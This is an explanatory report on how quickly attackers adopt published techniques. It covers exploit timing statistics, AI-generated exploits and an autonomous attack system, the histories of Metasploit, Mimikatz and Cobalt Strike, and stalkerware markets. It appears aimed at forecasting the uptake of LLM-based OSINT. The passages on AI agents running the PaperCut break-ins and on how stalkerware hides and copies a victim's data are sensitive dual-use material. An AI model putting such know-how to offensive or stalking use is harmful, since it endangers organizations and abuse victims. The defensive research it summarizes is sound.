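Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, tracks the average time between a flaw's patch and its first known use by attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the average first use as 63 days after the patch for 2018, one day before it for 2024 and an estimated seven days before it for 2025.

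A negative figure means that attackers, on average, used flaws before they were patched. If attackers use one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after, the average is minus seven days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch. A negative average therefore doesn't show that most flaws are attacked before a patch exists, although Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes attacks before a patch as routine in Mandiant's cases.

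Attackers can't copy a technique before it is published, so faster copying alone could bring the average down towards zero but not to minus seven. Some attackers must have found flaws themselves or bought them from someone who had. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days.

Zero-days also spread to other groups after publication. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and three more used it afterwards. Only the later groups help show how publication spreads a technique, since the earlier groups didn't rely on it.

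Other records give a very different number. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's CVE entry to the first evidence of attacks was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which maintains a large list of exploited flaws. Only 23% of the flaws newly added to that list had evidence of attacks on or before the day of the CVE entry, down from 29% the year before. Mandiant's figure is an average over break-ins serious enough for someone to hire investigators, and a few very early attacks pull it down. VulnCheck's list also includes many flaws in ordinary website plugins.

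### The flood of flaws in 2026

The number of recorded flaws has risen much faster than forecast. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. In July, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) had relayed a revised forecast of roughly 66,000 for the whole year, already well above the original one, but the count was over 67,000 by late September. Experts then projected 96,000 by the end of December, and the count passed that in less than two months. Forecasts based on earlier years were too low because AI had made flaws much easier to find.

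Attackers have not kept up with the growth in published flaws either. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The number of exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, in line with earlier years.

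Some of the 495 were older flaws, so 1.4% is a ratio of two separate counts, not the share of one group that was attacked. Evidence of attacks also takes time to surface, so the figure for recent flaws will probably rise. The share was similar for flaws published in 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*, attackers used 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1%.

Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on the company's research, that 141 flaws were both published and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers attribute the increase to the fast use of known flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. If they are right, the trend behind Mandiant's negative average has been replaced, at least for now, by faster exploitation after publication.

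### Exploits that AI wrote

AI is a plausible reason for the faster copying, because LLMs are good at the tedious work of comparing old and new code to see what a patch changed.

Security researchers used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day of the PaperCut flaws' details coming out, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). A mass attack began four days after disclosure, probably with exploits its operators had built using LLMs. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) describes AI agents running the campaign, which reached 440 servers in 48 countries and broke into some in under 30 seconds.

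Google's researchers have also found an attacker's system that works without human help. It watches popular web software for new patches, looks for the flaw each one fixes, drafts an exploit and runs it. They discovered the system on an exposed server that also held victims' data. Two months earlier, they had said they had not seen a fully autonomous attack in real use.

AI can also help find flaws that nobody has published. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe 2026, *Google Reports a First*). Researchers at the security company XBOW took six days to build an attack on the Chrome browser from three separate flaws, using a publicly available OpenAI model (The Hacker News 2026, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model*).

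It is therefore getting much easier to write an exploit, but also to publish one that doesn't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked over 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, and much of the AI-generated code was broken or fake. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a project on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code.

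Attackers do not seem to favor the flaws that AI finds. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, almost exactly the rate for flaws in general. So far AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and having a working exploit much more than it has increased the share of flaws that attackers want to exploit.

### Applying this to other techniques

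In these records, most published techniques never see real use, and the few that do often see it within days or weeks. The 1% and 4% rates of use don't give the odds that LLM-based OSINT will catch on, because the thousands of unused flaws include many in obscure products and many that give an attacker very little. Attackers pick flaws that are reliable and affect a lot of targets. The 63 flaws in the telescope study had a median severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Many people already want to find out who runs an account, and there are a great many accounts, so LLM-based OSINT belongs in the small group of techniques that people use, and the main question is how quickly they will use it.

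The exploit record may overstate how quickly people will start using AI tools to investigate others. Attackers have to hurry because each installed patch removes a target, but someone who wants to unmask a pseudonymous account has no such deadline. The account's posts will probably still be there next year, when models will be better and cheaper. Use of these tools could start more slowly than use of a good exploit and then keep growing, whereas attacks on a software flaw usually peak early and fade.

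## Who took up Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

An exploit works on fewer machines as people patch the flaw it uses, but a framework stays useful because its users can replace an exploit that no longer works and keep the payloads, the console for managing hijacked machines, and their own practice with the tool. Much of what a framework does also requires no software flaw. Intruders already inside a network can often use ordinary features of Windows to collect passwords, reach other machines and avoid notice. According to CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, an alert by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, attackers usually get in through unpatched software or a badly configured system, then bring in public tools.

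LLM-based OSINT is more like a framework than an exploit, because a newer model can replace an older one without changes to the instructions. The histories of a few well-known attack tools are therefore a reasonable guide to how its use might grow over several years.

### Metasploit and its modules

According to Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), version 1.0 of HD Moore's Metasploit came out on October 6, 2003 with 11 exploits, and version 2.0 had 18 six months later. The count reached 177 in March 2007, 716 in August 2011 and 1,000 in December 2012. Contributors added about one exploit a week between 2004 and 2007, and about four a week by 2012. Rapid7, a security company, later took over the project and paid people to work on it full time, but outside researchers and hobbyists still wrote more than half of the exploits.

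Core Impact and Canvas already did much the same job for customers who could afford them. According to a survey of security tools from the period, Metasploit "simply brought this capability to the masses". The number of modules can't confirm that, because it measures what Metasploit offered, not who used it.

### What the honeypots recorded

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) wanted to know how much of the attack traffic on the internet came from "script kiddies", novices who run other people's tools without understanding them. Nothing in an attack shows whether a novice or a criminal gang launched it, so they searched for traces of Metasploit, which they took to be the tool novices would most likely use.

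Their data came from the Leurré.com project, which had run identical honeypots for almost four years, by then on about 50 platforms in 30 countries. Each platform imitated three machines and recorded all their traffic. The project sorted the visiting addresses into clusters that had behaved so similarly towards a platform that they had probably run the same tool.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attacked one of the platforms in a laboratory to learn what Metasploit's attacks looked like to their targets. Their script launched the exploits in version 2.7 with every payload, against every combination of the three imitation machines, and produced about 4,000 recordings. They compared these with the roughly 150,000 clusters in the project's database by the sequence of ports (the numbered channels through which programs communicate), the number of machines attacked and the number of packets each machine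 received. About 19,000 clusters matched.

Many of those matches were probably false. One exploit matched 3,287 clusters, since many unrelated programs contact the same ports in the same way. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore kept a cluster only if its activity changed around the date when Metasploit released the matching module. The cluster had to either first appear no earlier than about three days before the release or have an unusually busy day within five days of it. Its busiest day overall also had to fall within five days of the release. Only 700 clusters passed.

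In those 700, nearly all the activity came between the day before a module's release and two days after it, with the peak on day one. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier repeated the search using the dates of later Metasploit versions, in case the publicity had revived old modules, and found about 1,300 clusters with a similar pattern. In a last search, they dropped the condition on when clusters peaked and added 80 that had first appeared within two days of a release. These also showed a burst just after the release.

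Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found attacks that looked more like the work of a limited number of determined people who followed each release, probably controlled hijacked machines, tried the new module on the whole internet at once, and moved on. They had expected that if thousands of novices were using Metasploit, a few would notice a new module and tell others, and attacks would climb to a peak and then fall over days or weeks. They concluded that people who publish modules should know they are helping "well organized entities".

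The filter weakens this argument. If novices had taken up a module slowly, with the most attacks three weeks after its release, that cluster would have failed the five-day condition, and Ramirez-Silva and Dacier would have thrown it out along with the noise. So the slow curve is missing partly because their method removed slow curves. But the filter doesn't explain everything. It would have accepted a peak on day four as readily as one on day one, and it allowed for a long tail after the peak, but no such tail appeared. The 80 extra clusters support the same conclusion, but they are few and also had to start near a release.

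The honeypots also missed targeted attacks. Nobody had a reason to single them out, so they recorded only people who attacked large parts of the internet indiscriminately. They would not have recorded a teenager who ran Metasploit against a school's server, for example. Some of the traffic they did record may have come from other programs that exploited the same flaws, which would explain why some attacks started before the module was released.

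One burst of attacks does support the idea of organized users. On the day before a release, almost 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked only two of the platforms with a single exploit. One person with a botnet would explain this much better than 230 people acting independently. Overall, the attacks came from about 70 countries, which fits either a worldwide crowd or a few botnets.

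The study is therefore good evidence that organized people used new modules within a day or so, but weak evidence against use by novices, who may have come later and attacked targets they had chosen. Somebody who wants to unmask one particular account is like these novices, because they have already chosen a target.

### Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. An intruder who controls one machine can use it to collect the credentials of everyone logged in there, perhaps including an administrator whose password gives access to the rest of the network. CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* (2019) quotes Delpy describing it as "a little tool to play with Windows security".

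Delpy put no restriction on who could have Mimikatz. ADSecurity's *The History of Active Directory Security* dates the first public version to May 2011. A tool by Hernan Ochoa had already been able to extract credentials from memory since March 2010. At a 2012 talk that Compass Security wrote up, Delpy said Microsoft had told him the behavior he exploited was normal. His source code was online by then.

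Unknown intruders had already used Mimikatz in 2011 to get administrator credentials at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month of the compromise, according to CISA. If ADSecurity's date is right, criminals or spies were using Mimikatz within about seven months of its release, and possibly much sooner.

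Other people then made Mimikatz easier to use. In October 2013 Joe Bialek released a version that runs through PowerShell, the scripting system built into Windows, and can work entirely in memory, where security software has trouble isolating it. Metasploit and Empire both added Mimikatz, so their users no longer had to know much about how it worked. In 2017 the people behind NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware that spread by itself, built Mimikatz into it. NotPetya and a similar program, BadRabbit, took administrator credentials from thousands of computers and used them to reach more.

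Microsoft eventually changed how Windows stores passwords, and newer versions block or limit many of Mimikatz's features, but attackers still use the tool. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, links it to the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the Triton attack on an industrial safety system, and the SharePoint attacks of 2025, fourteen years after its release. It has remained useful because of old machines, new plug-ins and stolen hashes (scrambled passwords that Windows sometimes accepts in place of the real ones).

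### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is the best example of a tool whose maker tried to choose its users. Raphael Mudge, who had worked in security for the US Air Force, began in 2010 with Armitage, a free graphical interface for Metasploit. Cobalt Strike's short biography of him, *Raphael Mudge*, says he created Cobalt Strike in 2012 for realistic security tests and sold his interest to the company Fortra in 2020. Mudge writes on the Cobalt Strike website that he planned the first version to do what students had done by hand in a course he taught in 2011 on imitating real attackers.

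Mudge's company vetted buyers of Cobalt Strike and charged them a substantial fee. But it offered a trial that people could download immediately, and Recorded Future's *Out of the Blue* (2019) reports that hackers cracked the trial and sold unauthorized copies on dark web markets.

Vetting did not stop richer criminals either. Leaked records of the ransomware gang Conti, which Krebs on Security (2022) analyzed, show that it budgeted about $60,000 for a license. Half appears to have paid for the license itself and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang, so the restriction roughly doubled the price for Conti.

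The restriction did help in one way, because pirated copies couldn't always get updates. In January 2019 Mudge's company removed a stray space from the replies of Cobalt Strike servers. Servers running older copies kept sending the space, which researchers could use, along with other signs, to find them.

The earliest dated trace of abuse comes from an attack in China. A related file was uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, on May 2, 2015. Antiy's *Analysis of Samples Used in a Quasi-APT Attack Targeting Chinese Organizations* describes how the Chinese security company matched the attack to Cobalt Strike by comparing the malicious code with code it generated from the product. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is usually a state-backed group that works its way into a target and stays there. An earlier translation, *Analysis on APT-to-be Attack That Focusing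 on China's Government Agency*, identifies the target as a government agency.

Antiy called it a "quasi-APT" attack because it was as stealthy as a state operation, but the attackers had generated the malicious code with a commercial product instead of writing it. Antiy's analysts thought such products would let countries and organizations without much money or many elite hackers attempt similar attacks.

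In *Cobalt Strike* (2021), the email security company Proofpoint reports that it began to see criminals and spies use the tool in 2016. It attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified between 2016 and 2018 to well-resourced criminal organizations or APT groups. From 2019 to mid-2021 it could attribute only 15% of campaigns to any known group, and use by attackers rose 161% between 2019 and 2020. A cracked copy of version 4.0, released in March 2020, probably helped the tool spread, though the share of campaigns attributed to known groups had started falling before then.

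These figures suggest that a small number of capable groups came first and a larger, more mixed group of users followed three or four years later. The 15% probably overstates the change, because skilled groups hiding among the other users will have run some of the unattributed 85% of campaigns. Proofpoint itself points out that attribution gets harder when everyone uses the same tool.

By 2020, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike were widely used. Sharma's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers controlling malware in 2020. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122, together about a quarter. Recorded Future attributed the tools' popularity to their graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which help even inexperienced attackers, but several of the groups using them were state-sponsored.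 Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, published data collected over about three years from more than 24,000 Cobalt Strike servers. These counts can include servers run by authorized testers, which look much the same as attackers' servers.

JPCERT/CC's *CrossC2 Expanding Cobalt Strike Beacon to Cross-Platform Attacks* (2025) found that intruders in late 2024 were using a third-party extension that makes Cobalt Strike's implant run on Linux. A crackdown on pirated copies has since reduced the tool's use, but abuse.ch's *ThreatFox Database* still recorded new signs of it in September 2026.

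#### Did the vetting buy three years?

Attackers used the freely available Mimikatz within months of its release. Mudge released Cobalt Strike in June 2012 and sold it only to vetted buyers. The first dated trace of its abuse came nearly three years later. The vetting may explain the longer delay, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The 2012 version was mostly Armitage, which was free, plus a process for targeted attacks and a reporting feature for testers, so criminals had little reason to steal it. Mudge added Beacon, the quiet implant that attackers later valued most, during the following year. PowerShell support arrived in version 2.1, and only version 3.0, in September 2015, worked without Metasploit. Proofpoint saw attackers take up Cobalt Strike in 2016. The timing fits a tool that became worth stealing around 2015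 at least as well as it fits vetting that kept criminals out for three years. Vetting may still have delayed some people, especially those who couldn't crack software or pay a front company, but these dates can't show by how much.

### The free replacements

An attacker who can't get Cobalt Strike, or who worries that defenders will recognize it, can now choose among several free frameworks. Empire, a PowerShell toolkit from 2015, was an early one. CISA reports that the group APT19 used it against a multinational law firm in December 2017, and that an unknown attacker used it against a British energy company two months later. Defenders noticed the second intrusion because the attacker had left the default settings in place.

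BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) found tools made for penetration testing in 12% of attacks. Attackers were moving from popular tools to lesser-known ones such as Havoc, a free framework that corporate security products were worse at detecting. New frameworks therefore have a ready group of early users in experienced attackers who want tools that defenders haven't yet learned to recognize.

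AdaptixC2 shows how quickly attackers can now adopt a tool. It is free on GitHub, and Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Weaponizing Open Source AdaptixC2 Tied to Russian Underworld* reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks saw attackers use it in May 2025. Some of them made fake help desk calls, and one infection involved an AI-written script. By August, an affiliate of the Akira ransomware gang was using it. LinuxInsider's *Open-Source Security Tool AdaptixC2 Fueling Ransomware Attacks* reports that the Fog gang has used it too.

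The security company Silent Push traced the framework's main developer, who goes by "RalfHacker". eSecurity Planet's *AdaptixC2* describes the manual OSINT search. The researchers went from GitHub records to email addresses, found some of the addresses in leaked databases from hacking forums, and ended at a Russian-language Telegram channel that advertised updates to the tool. They did not find enough evidence to say whether the developer had taken part in any crime. The usual story, in which testers build a tool and criminals take it, may not quite apply here.

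AI has begun to run attacks as well as write parts of them, as in the PaperCut campaign of 2026. The automated exploit-writing system that Google's researchers found that year was an attacker's private tool. It has been used but not released, so we can't use it to measure how long a public tool takes to spread. If its owner sold or leaked it, its new users would need even less skill than Cobalt Strike requires.

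### Which groups reuse which code

Most of this history comes from incidents that somebody chose to write up. In 2020, Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for a more systematic record by searching attackers' malware for the tools' code.

Open-source code is hard to recognize in malware because compiling it changes how it looks, and the result varies with the compiler's settings. For *The OST map*, Litvak compiled each open-source tool in many configurations to collect the patterns its code could produce, then searched for those patterns in known malware. The Daily Swig (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had already tied to particular groups. He added 29 script-based tools from the companies' written reports. Searching for code patterns can find borrowed code that nobody had mentioned, such as a small library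 inside a larger program.

The projects that attackers borrowed most were libraries for injecting code into a computer's memory and remote access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from a distance. Two remote access tools, Empire and Quasar, were among the most borrowed. Litvak sorted the borrowers into three groups by skill. The least skilled copied and pasted code they barely understood, and often forgot to delete text that revealed its source. A middle group, mostly ordinary cybercriminals, understood the tools well enough to adapt them. The most skilled, often but not always state-backed, worked them carefully into their own toolsets.

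Skilled groups could use public tools to avoid being identified, not just to save effort. The espionage group Turla had been using Metasploit for two years to get into its victims' systems. If an attempt failed, the victim would find only traces of a tool that anybody could have used. Litvak thought criminals used public tools mainly to save money, because gangs have to be more careful with their resources than governments, which can afford to build their own tools.

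Litvak's most useful finding for a forecast is that attackers used a tool less often when it was technically harder to use, according to Malwarebytes' *VideoBytes* (2020), a summary of his conference talk. This suggests that added complexity might put off some criminals, which is plausible and agrees with what Recorded Future said about graphical interfaces and documentation. But the finding is a correlation across tools that also differ in other ways. Nearly all malware has some use for memory injection, whereas few attackers need specialized tools, which tend to be complicated. Litvak's method may also miss complex tools more often, because the people who can use them are better at disguising their code.

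He told The Daily Swig that he had doubts about how beneficial the all-in-one frameworks are, but he didn't claim to have settled the argument over releasing such tools.

If difficulty deters attackers, a consumer assistant that takes requests in plain language should deter hardly anyone, at least until it refuses a request or identifies the wrong person.

### How long adoption took

The table gives the earliest abuse that these sources document. Real first use could have been earlier in every row.

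| Tool | Release | First documented abuse | First adopters | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | October 2003, free | Between 2004 and 2007, often within a day or two of a module's release | Unidentified people attacking machines worldwide, probably with botnets | Espionage groups such as Turla; criminals of all levels |
| Mimikatz | May 2011, free | 2011, at DigiNotar | Unidentified intruders | Organized crime and state-backed groups; the makers of NotPetya in 2017 |
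| Cobalt Strike | June 2012, sold to vetted buyers | May 2015 | Unidentified attackers of a Chinese government agency | Well-resourced gangs and spies from 2016; a much more mixed crowd from 2019 |
| Empire | 2015, free | December 2017 | APT19 | State-backed groups and criminals of varying ability |
| AdaptixC2 | By spring 2025, free | May 2025 | Intruders, some posing as help desk staff | Ransomware gangs, including Akira affiliates and Fog |

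Even the release date of Mimikatz is uncertain. CISA says that Delpy developed it in 2007, while ADSecurity dates the first release to 2011. Both could be right if he kept it to himself at first, but if copies were circulating before 2011, attackers took years, not months, to adopt it.

The dates of first abuse depend on a defender noticing an attack, recognizing the tool and publishing the finding. Abuse of Cobalt Strike is especially hard to identify because it can look just like an authorized test. The May 2015 date is also uncertain because it is the day somebody uploaded a file, and Antiy's analysts couldn't be sure the file belonged to the attack they were investigating.

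Defenders also watch much more closely than they used to. In 2004 a few honeypot projects were looking for Metasploit, while in 2025 several companies were tracking AdaptixC2 within months and publishing ways to detect it. Some of the apparent speed-up between Cobalt Strike and AdaptixC2 must come from better monitoring, but no one has measured how much.

The table covers Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, which are famous partly because attackers took them up. A framework that no criminal used leaves no incident reports to count. The table therefore suggests how long adoption takes when it happens, but not how often it happens. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* has the same limitation, because it lists tools that known groups have obtained.

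Almost all of these records come from companies that protect organizations. These companies are good at finding the gangs and spies who attack organizations, but they would rarely notice someone using the same tools to read a former partner's messages. Security companies only began to count such users properly when they started looking for stalkerware on phones.

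## How stalkerware spread and who uses it

Most people who install stalkerware have temporary physical access to the victim's phone and know how to unlock it. *Catch Me If You Scan* (Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings) examined 82 versions of four well-known families of Android stalkerware, released between 2012 and 2025, and every family needed this access. The installer approves the permissions the app requests. The app then typically hides its icon, starts again whenever the phone restarts, and copies messages, photos and locations to the seller's servers. The buyer logs in to a web page to see them. A few apps instead connect the victim's phone directly to the buyer's.

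iPhones are harder to bug. According to Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023*, an abuser would first have to "jailbreak" the phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on what it can run. Whittaker, in *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, notes that some abusers go through the victim's iCloud account instead, where Apple stores copies of a phone's data.

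Stalkerware doesn't need a software flaw because it uses functions that Android offers every developer, such as starting up with the phone, running tasks on a schedule, and reading on-screen text (a feature meant for people with disabilities). Android's permission requests protect the phone's owner only if the owner is the one answering them.

Stalkerware therefore didn't depend on a discovery that someone could publish or withhold, and its makers could go straight to packaging. Vijay and colleagues searched 75 official versions for shared servers, developers' email addresses and unusual code, and found no sign that the four families had a common source. Yet nearly all the apps started when the phone did, and three of the families used the same accessibility feature to read messages in other apps. Rival companies had arrived at the same design separately or by looking at each other's products,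 so keeping one company's code secret would hardly have slowed the others.

### The companies and their products

The oldest version that Vijay and colleagues analyzed dates from March 2012. Its maker marketed it as an anti-theft app, but it could already hide its icon and restart itself. Another company, LetMeSpy, held victims' call logs and text messages going back to 2013, according to Schneier on Security's *Stalkerware Vendor Hacked*.

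Most sellers have since used a similar cover story, offering to find a stolen phone, protect a child or monitor employees. Some are more open about the spying. The seller of one of the four families advertised it for spying on partners before giving it a name that suggests parental control. Two of the companies run blogs that rank their own app above its rivals, as an ordinary software company might.

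Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* found stalkerware for as little as $7 a month. All four families that Vijay and colleagues studied charge a subscription for their most invasive features, usually after a free trial or alongside a limited free version.

There are fewer stalkerware products than brands. The news site TechCrunch identified nine apps in one network that looked and worked almost identically, according to the digital rights group EFF. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, detected 195 stalkerware apps in 2023. But when EFF (2025) and the testing company AV-Comparatives tested antivirus programs against the most popular stalkerware, counting near-copies once, they used 17 products, down from 20 in 2020 and 2021.

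Stalkerware buyers need some skill, though not much. In June 2024 hacktivists stole and published a huge amount of data from the company mSpy. Have I Been Pwned's *mSpy (2024) Data Breach*, an entry on a site where people can check whether a breach exposed their details, describes most of the data as support tickets from people who wanted help installing the software. These customers had a finished product and still got stuck. Stalkerware companies dealt with this by running a help desk, which doesn't come with a research paper.

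Sellers have also kept their apps working as Google tightened Android's rules. Many of Google's newer privacy protections apply only to apps built for newer versions of Android, so developers who sold through their own websites often kept building for old ones. Those who wanted to stay in Google's store removed the most invasive features from the store version, and some offered a fuller version elsewhere. When Android began to require a visible notice from certain apps running in the background, one company titled its notice "Foreground Service", a term most victims would not understand. Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's rules mostly moved the abusive features somewhere else.

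### Ordinary apps that work as stalkerware

Someone who wants to spy on a partner may not need a stalkerware company. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) searched the web and app stores as an abuser might, starting with phrases such as "track wife's location" and adding searches that the stores suggested. They used a machine-learning classifier to pick out the apps likely to be useful for spying, based on their descriptions.

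Chatterjee and colleagues found several hundred apps that an abuser could use. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps, meant for things like child safety or finding a lost phone. The researchers counted an app as dual-use only if its main purpose was to let another person collect data, track a location or control a device. It also had to keep working after setup without any action by the phone's user, and the victim most likely would not want it there.

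Chatterjee and colleagues also found many online guides explaining which of these apps to use against a partner and how to set them up. Some developers encouraged such use in their advertising, blogs and replies to customers. Victims had much less help, since dedicated anti-spyware tools for phones detected fewer than 7% of the samples.

*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* searched Google's app store in 15 languages and 27 countries over 47 days in the spring of 2020 and collected 51,868 apps. The researchers sorted samples from each language by hand, labeled 854 apps as dual-use, and estimated that the whole collection held 3,988. English searches did not find 28% of the labeled apps, so English-only studies had missed a good part of the available apps. Google blocked 80% of the study's explicit English searches about spying on a partner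 but none of those in Hindi, Chinese or four other languages.

A crawl that ended in June 2020 found 563 dual-use apps through English-language searches from the United States, compared with a 2018 total of 2,473 that draws on work by Chatterjee and colleagues and related projects. About 83% of the older apps had left Google Play. Its researchers suggest that Google's August 2020 stalkerware policy may be part of the reason, but that policy came too late to explain why the crawl found fewer apps. Google's 2018 restrictions on apps that read call logs and text messages fit the dates better, although nobody has tested that explanation.

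### Counting the users

Kaspersky has published the longest run of figures on stalkerware. It counts how many users of its phone security software had stalkerware, or an attempt to install it, detected on their devices.

| Period | Kaspersky users affected |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 |
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2020 | 53,870 |
| 2021 | about 32,700 |
| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |
| 2024–2025 | over 34,000 |

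The 2021 figure is the five-year total of 127,000 in Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026) minus the figures for the later years.

The last row probably covers little more than one year. Digital Terminal's *India Records Highest Tech-Enabled Abuse Burden in APAC, Says Kaspersky* splits the Indian figure into 2,148 devices in 2024 and 264 in "early 2025". If the worldwide count covers the same months and divides in the same proportions, about 31,000 users were affected in 2024, almost the same number as in 2023. If it covers two full years, the annual number nearly halved.

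Much of the rise in 2019 may have come from better detection, which Kaspersky itself gives as one possible reason. That April, it added an alert to its Android app that warns users specifically about stalkerware. The number of affected users rose from 4,315 in March to 7,075 in April and reached 11,052 in December. Stalkerware use itself is unlikely to have grown 64% between March and April.

The counts also miss victims without Kaspersky's software on their phones, and nearly a third of the victims counted in 2023 were in Russia. Kaspersky says only that "millions" of people share data with it, so outsiders can't turn the count into a rate or tell whether it fell because the company lost customers. An abuser with physical access to the phone can also turn off its security software, and EFF found that some stalkerware comes with instructions for disabling Google's built-in scanner.

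Other companies have reported different trends. Malwarebytes' detections of monitoring apps rose 565% between January and December 2020, and its detections of spyware rose 1,055%, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware. Kaspersky's total for 2020 was a fifth lower than for 2019. Vijay and colleagues cite a 239% increase in stalkerware encounters from 2020 to 2023, reported by the security company Avast. Kaspersky's count fell by more than 40% over the same period. The companies have different customers and count differently, so none of their figures is a reliable measure of the whole market.

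#### What the breaches exposed

Stalkerware companies protect their own data badly. Whittaker, a journalist who has investigated the industry since 2020, counts at least 26 operations that have been hacked or have otherwise exposed data since 2017. The leaks include customer lists, which show the scale of the business much better than antivirus software can.

The mSpy data contained 2.4 million email addresses. In February 2025 a flaw exposed the customers of three related services, Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie. Malwarebytes' *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025) lists 1.81 million addresses from Cocospy and 880,167 from Spyic, and Have I Been Pwned's *Spyzie Data Breach* lists almost 519,000 from Spyzie. CyberInsider reports that 1.97 million account records were taken from SpyX and two clones in 2024. According to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records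 leaked by hacktivists*, a hacktivist stole 536,000 customer records, with purchases and partial card details, from a company behind several more apps in February 2026.

These breaches add up to about eight million records, but that is not the number of people who spied on someone. The records built up over years, and the same person may appear on several lists. Some customers were parents monitoring a young child, some only tried a free version, and some of the addresses in mSpy's support tickets may belong to people who never bought anything.

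Two smaller breaches give a rough ratio of customers to victims. The 2025 Catwatchful leak covered about 62,000 user accounts and data from 26,000 phones, according to TechRadar's *Security breach reveals Catwatchful spyware is snooping on thousands of phones*. LetMeSpy had 26,000 customers and records from at least 13,000 phones. Both had about two accounts for every phone. If the larger companies had similar ratios, eight million customer records would mean roughly four million phones.

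That estimate rests on two small companies, and LetMeSpy said it deleted data from inactive accounts, which would make its number of phones too low. But even a quarter of the estimate would be well above the roughly 290,000 cases that Kaspersky has counted since 2018. The breaches also cover only hacked companies.

Surveys suggest even wider use, though their questions are looser. For its 2023 report, Kaspersky commissioned online interviews with 21,000 people in 21 countries who were or had been in a relationship. Of them, 12% admitted to installing stalkerware or changing settings on a partner's phone, though changing settings could mean only turning on location sharing. In the same survey, 7% said someone had secretly put stalkerware on their device, but only 37% of respondents were confident they knew what stalkerware was.

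None of these figures cover stalkerware's early years. Kaspersky's series starts in 2018, at least six years after the earliest product that Vijay and colleagues examined, so nobody recorded how fast stalkerware spread at first. Data on that early spread would be the most useful for predicting how fast another consumer tool will spread.

### Why Kaspersky's count stopped rising

Since 2021 Kaspersky's figure has stayed close to 30,000 a year. One possible reason is that most people who want stalkerware already know where to get it, so the number who use it each year no longer grows. Kaspersky's surveys, which don't depend on any security software, offer some support. In 2021, 14% of respondents said a partner had installed an app or changed settings on their phone, compared with 13% in the 2024 interviews.

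But saturation can't explain why the count fell by half between 2019 and 2021. A sponsored article on MSSP Alert, a trade news site, links the surge in detections during 2020 to coronavirus restrictions and the decline in 2021 to their easing, though it calls the causes unclear. That explanation fits Malwarebytes' figures well enough, but it fits Kaspersky's badly because those were already falling in 2020.

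Another possible reason is that stalkerware has become better at hiding, since Kaspersky's count leaves out any that its software can't detect. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Kaspersky detected 16 of the 17 products in the EFF's 2025 test. Detection had improved across much of the industry since 2021, when only one antivirus program detected every product and the next best detected 80% to 85%. Google's scanner, which many Android phones run by default, detected only 53% in 2025. However, the tests covered popular products, so a rare one might still go undetected, and Kaspersky has found 33 new stalkerware families in the past five years.

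The third explanation is that abusers have moved to other tools. Both EFF and the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) suggest that cheap Bluetooth trackers, such as Apple's AirTags, may be drawing customers away from stalkerware. A tracker needs no access to the phone and no monthly payment, and it reveals the victim's location, which many abusers seem to care about most. Location tracking was common before these tags became popular. In a National Public Radio survey of 72 domestic violence shelters, 85% of the workers said they had helped victims whose abusers tracked them by GPS.

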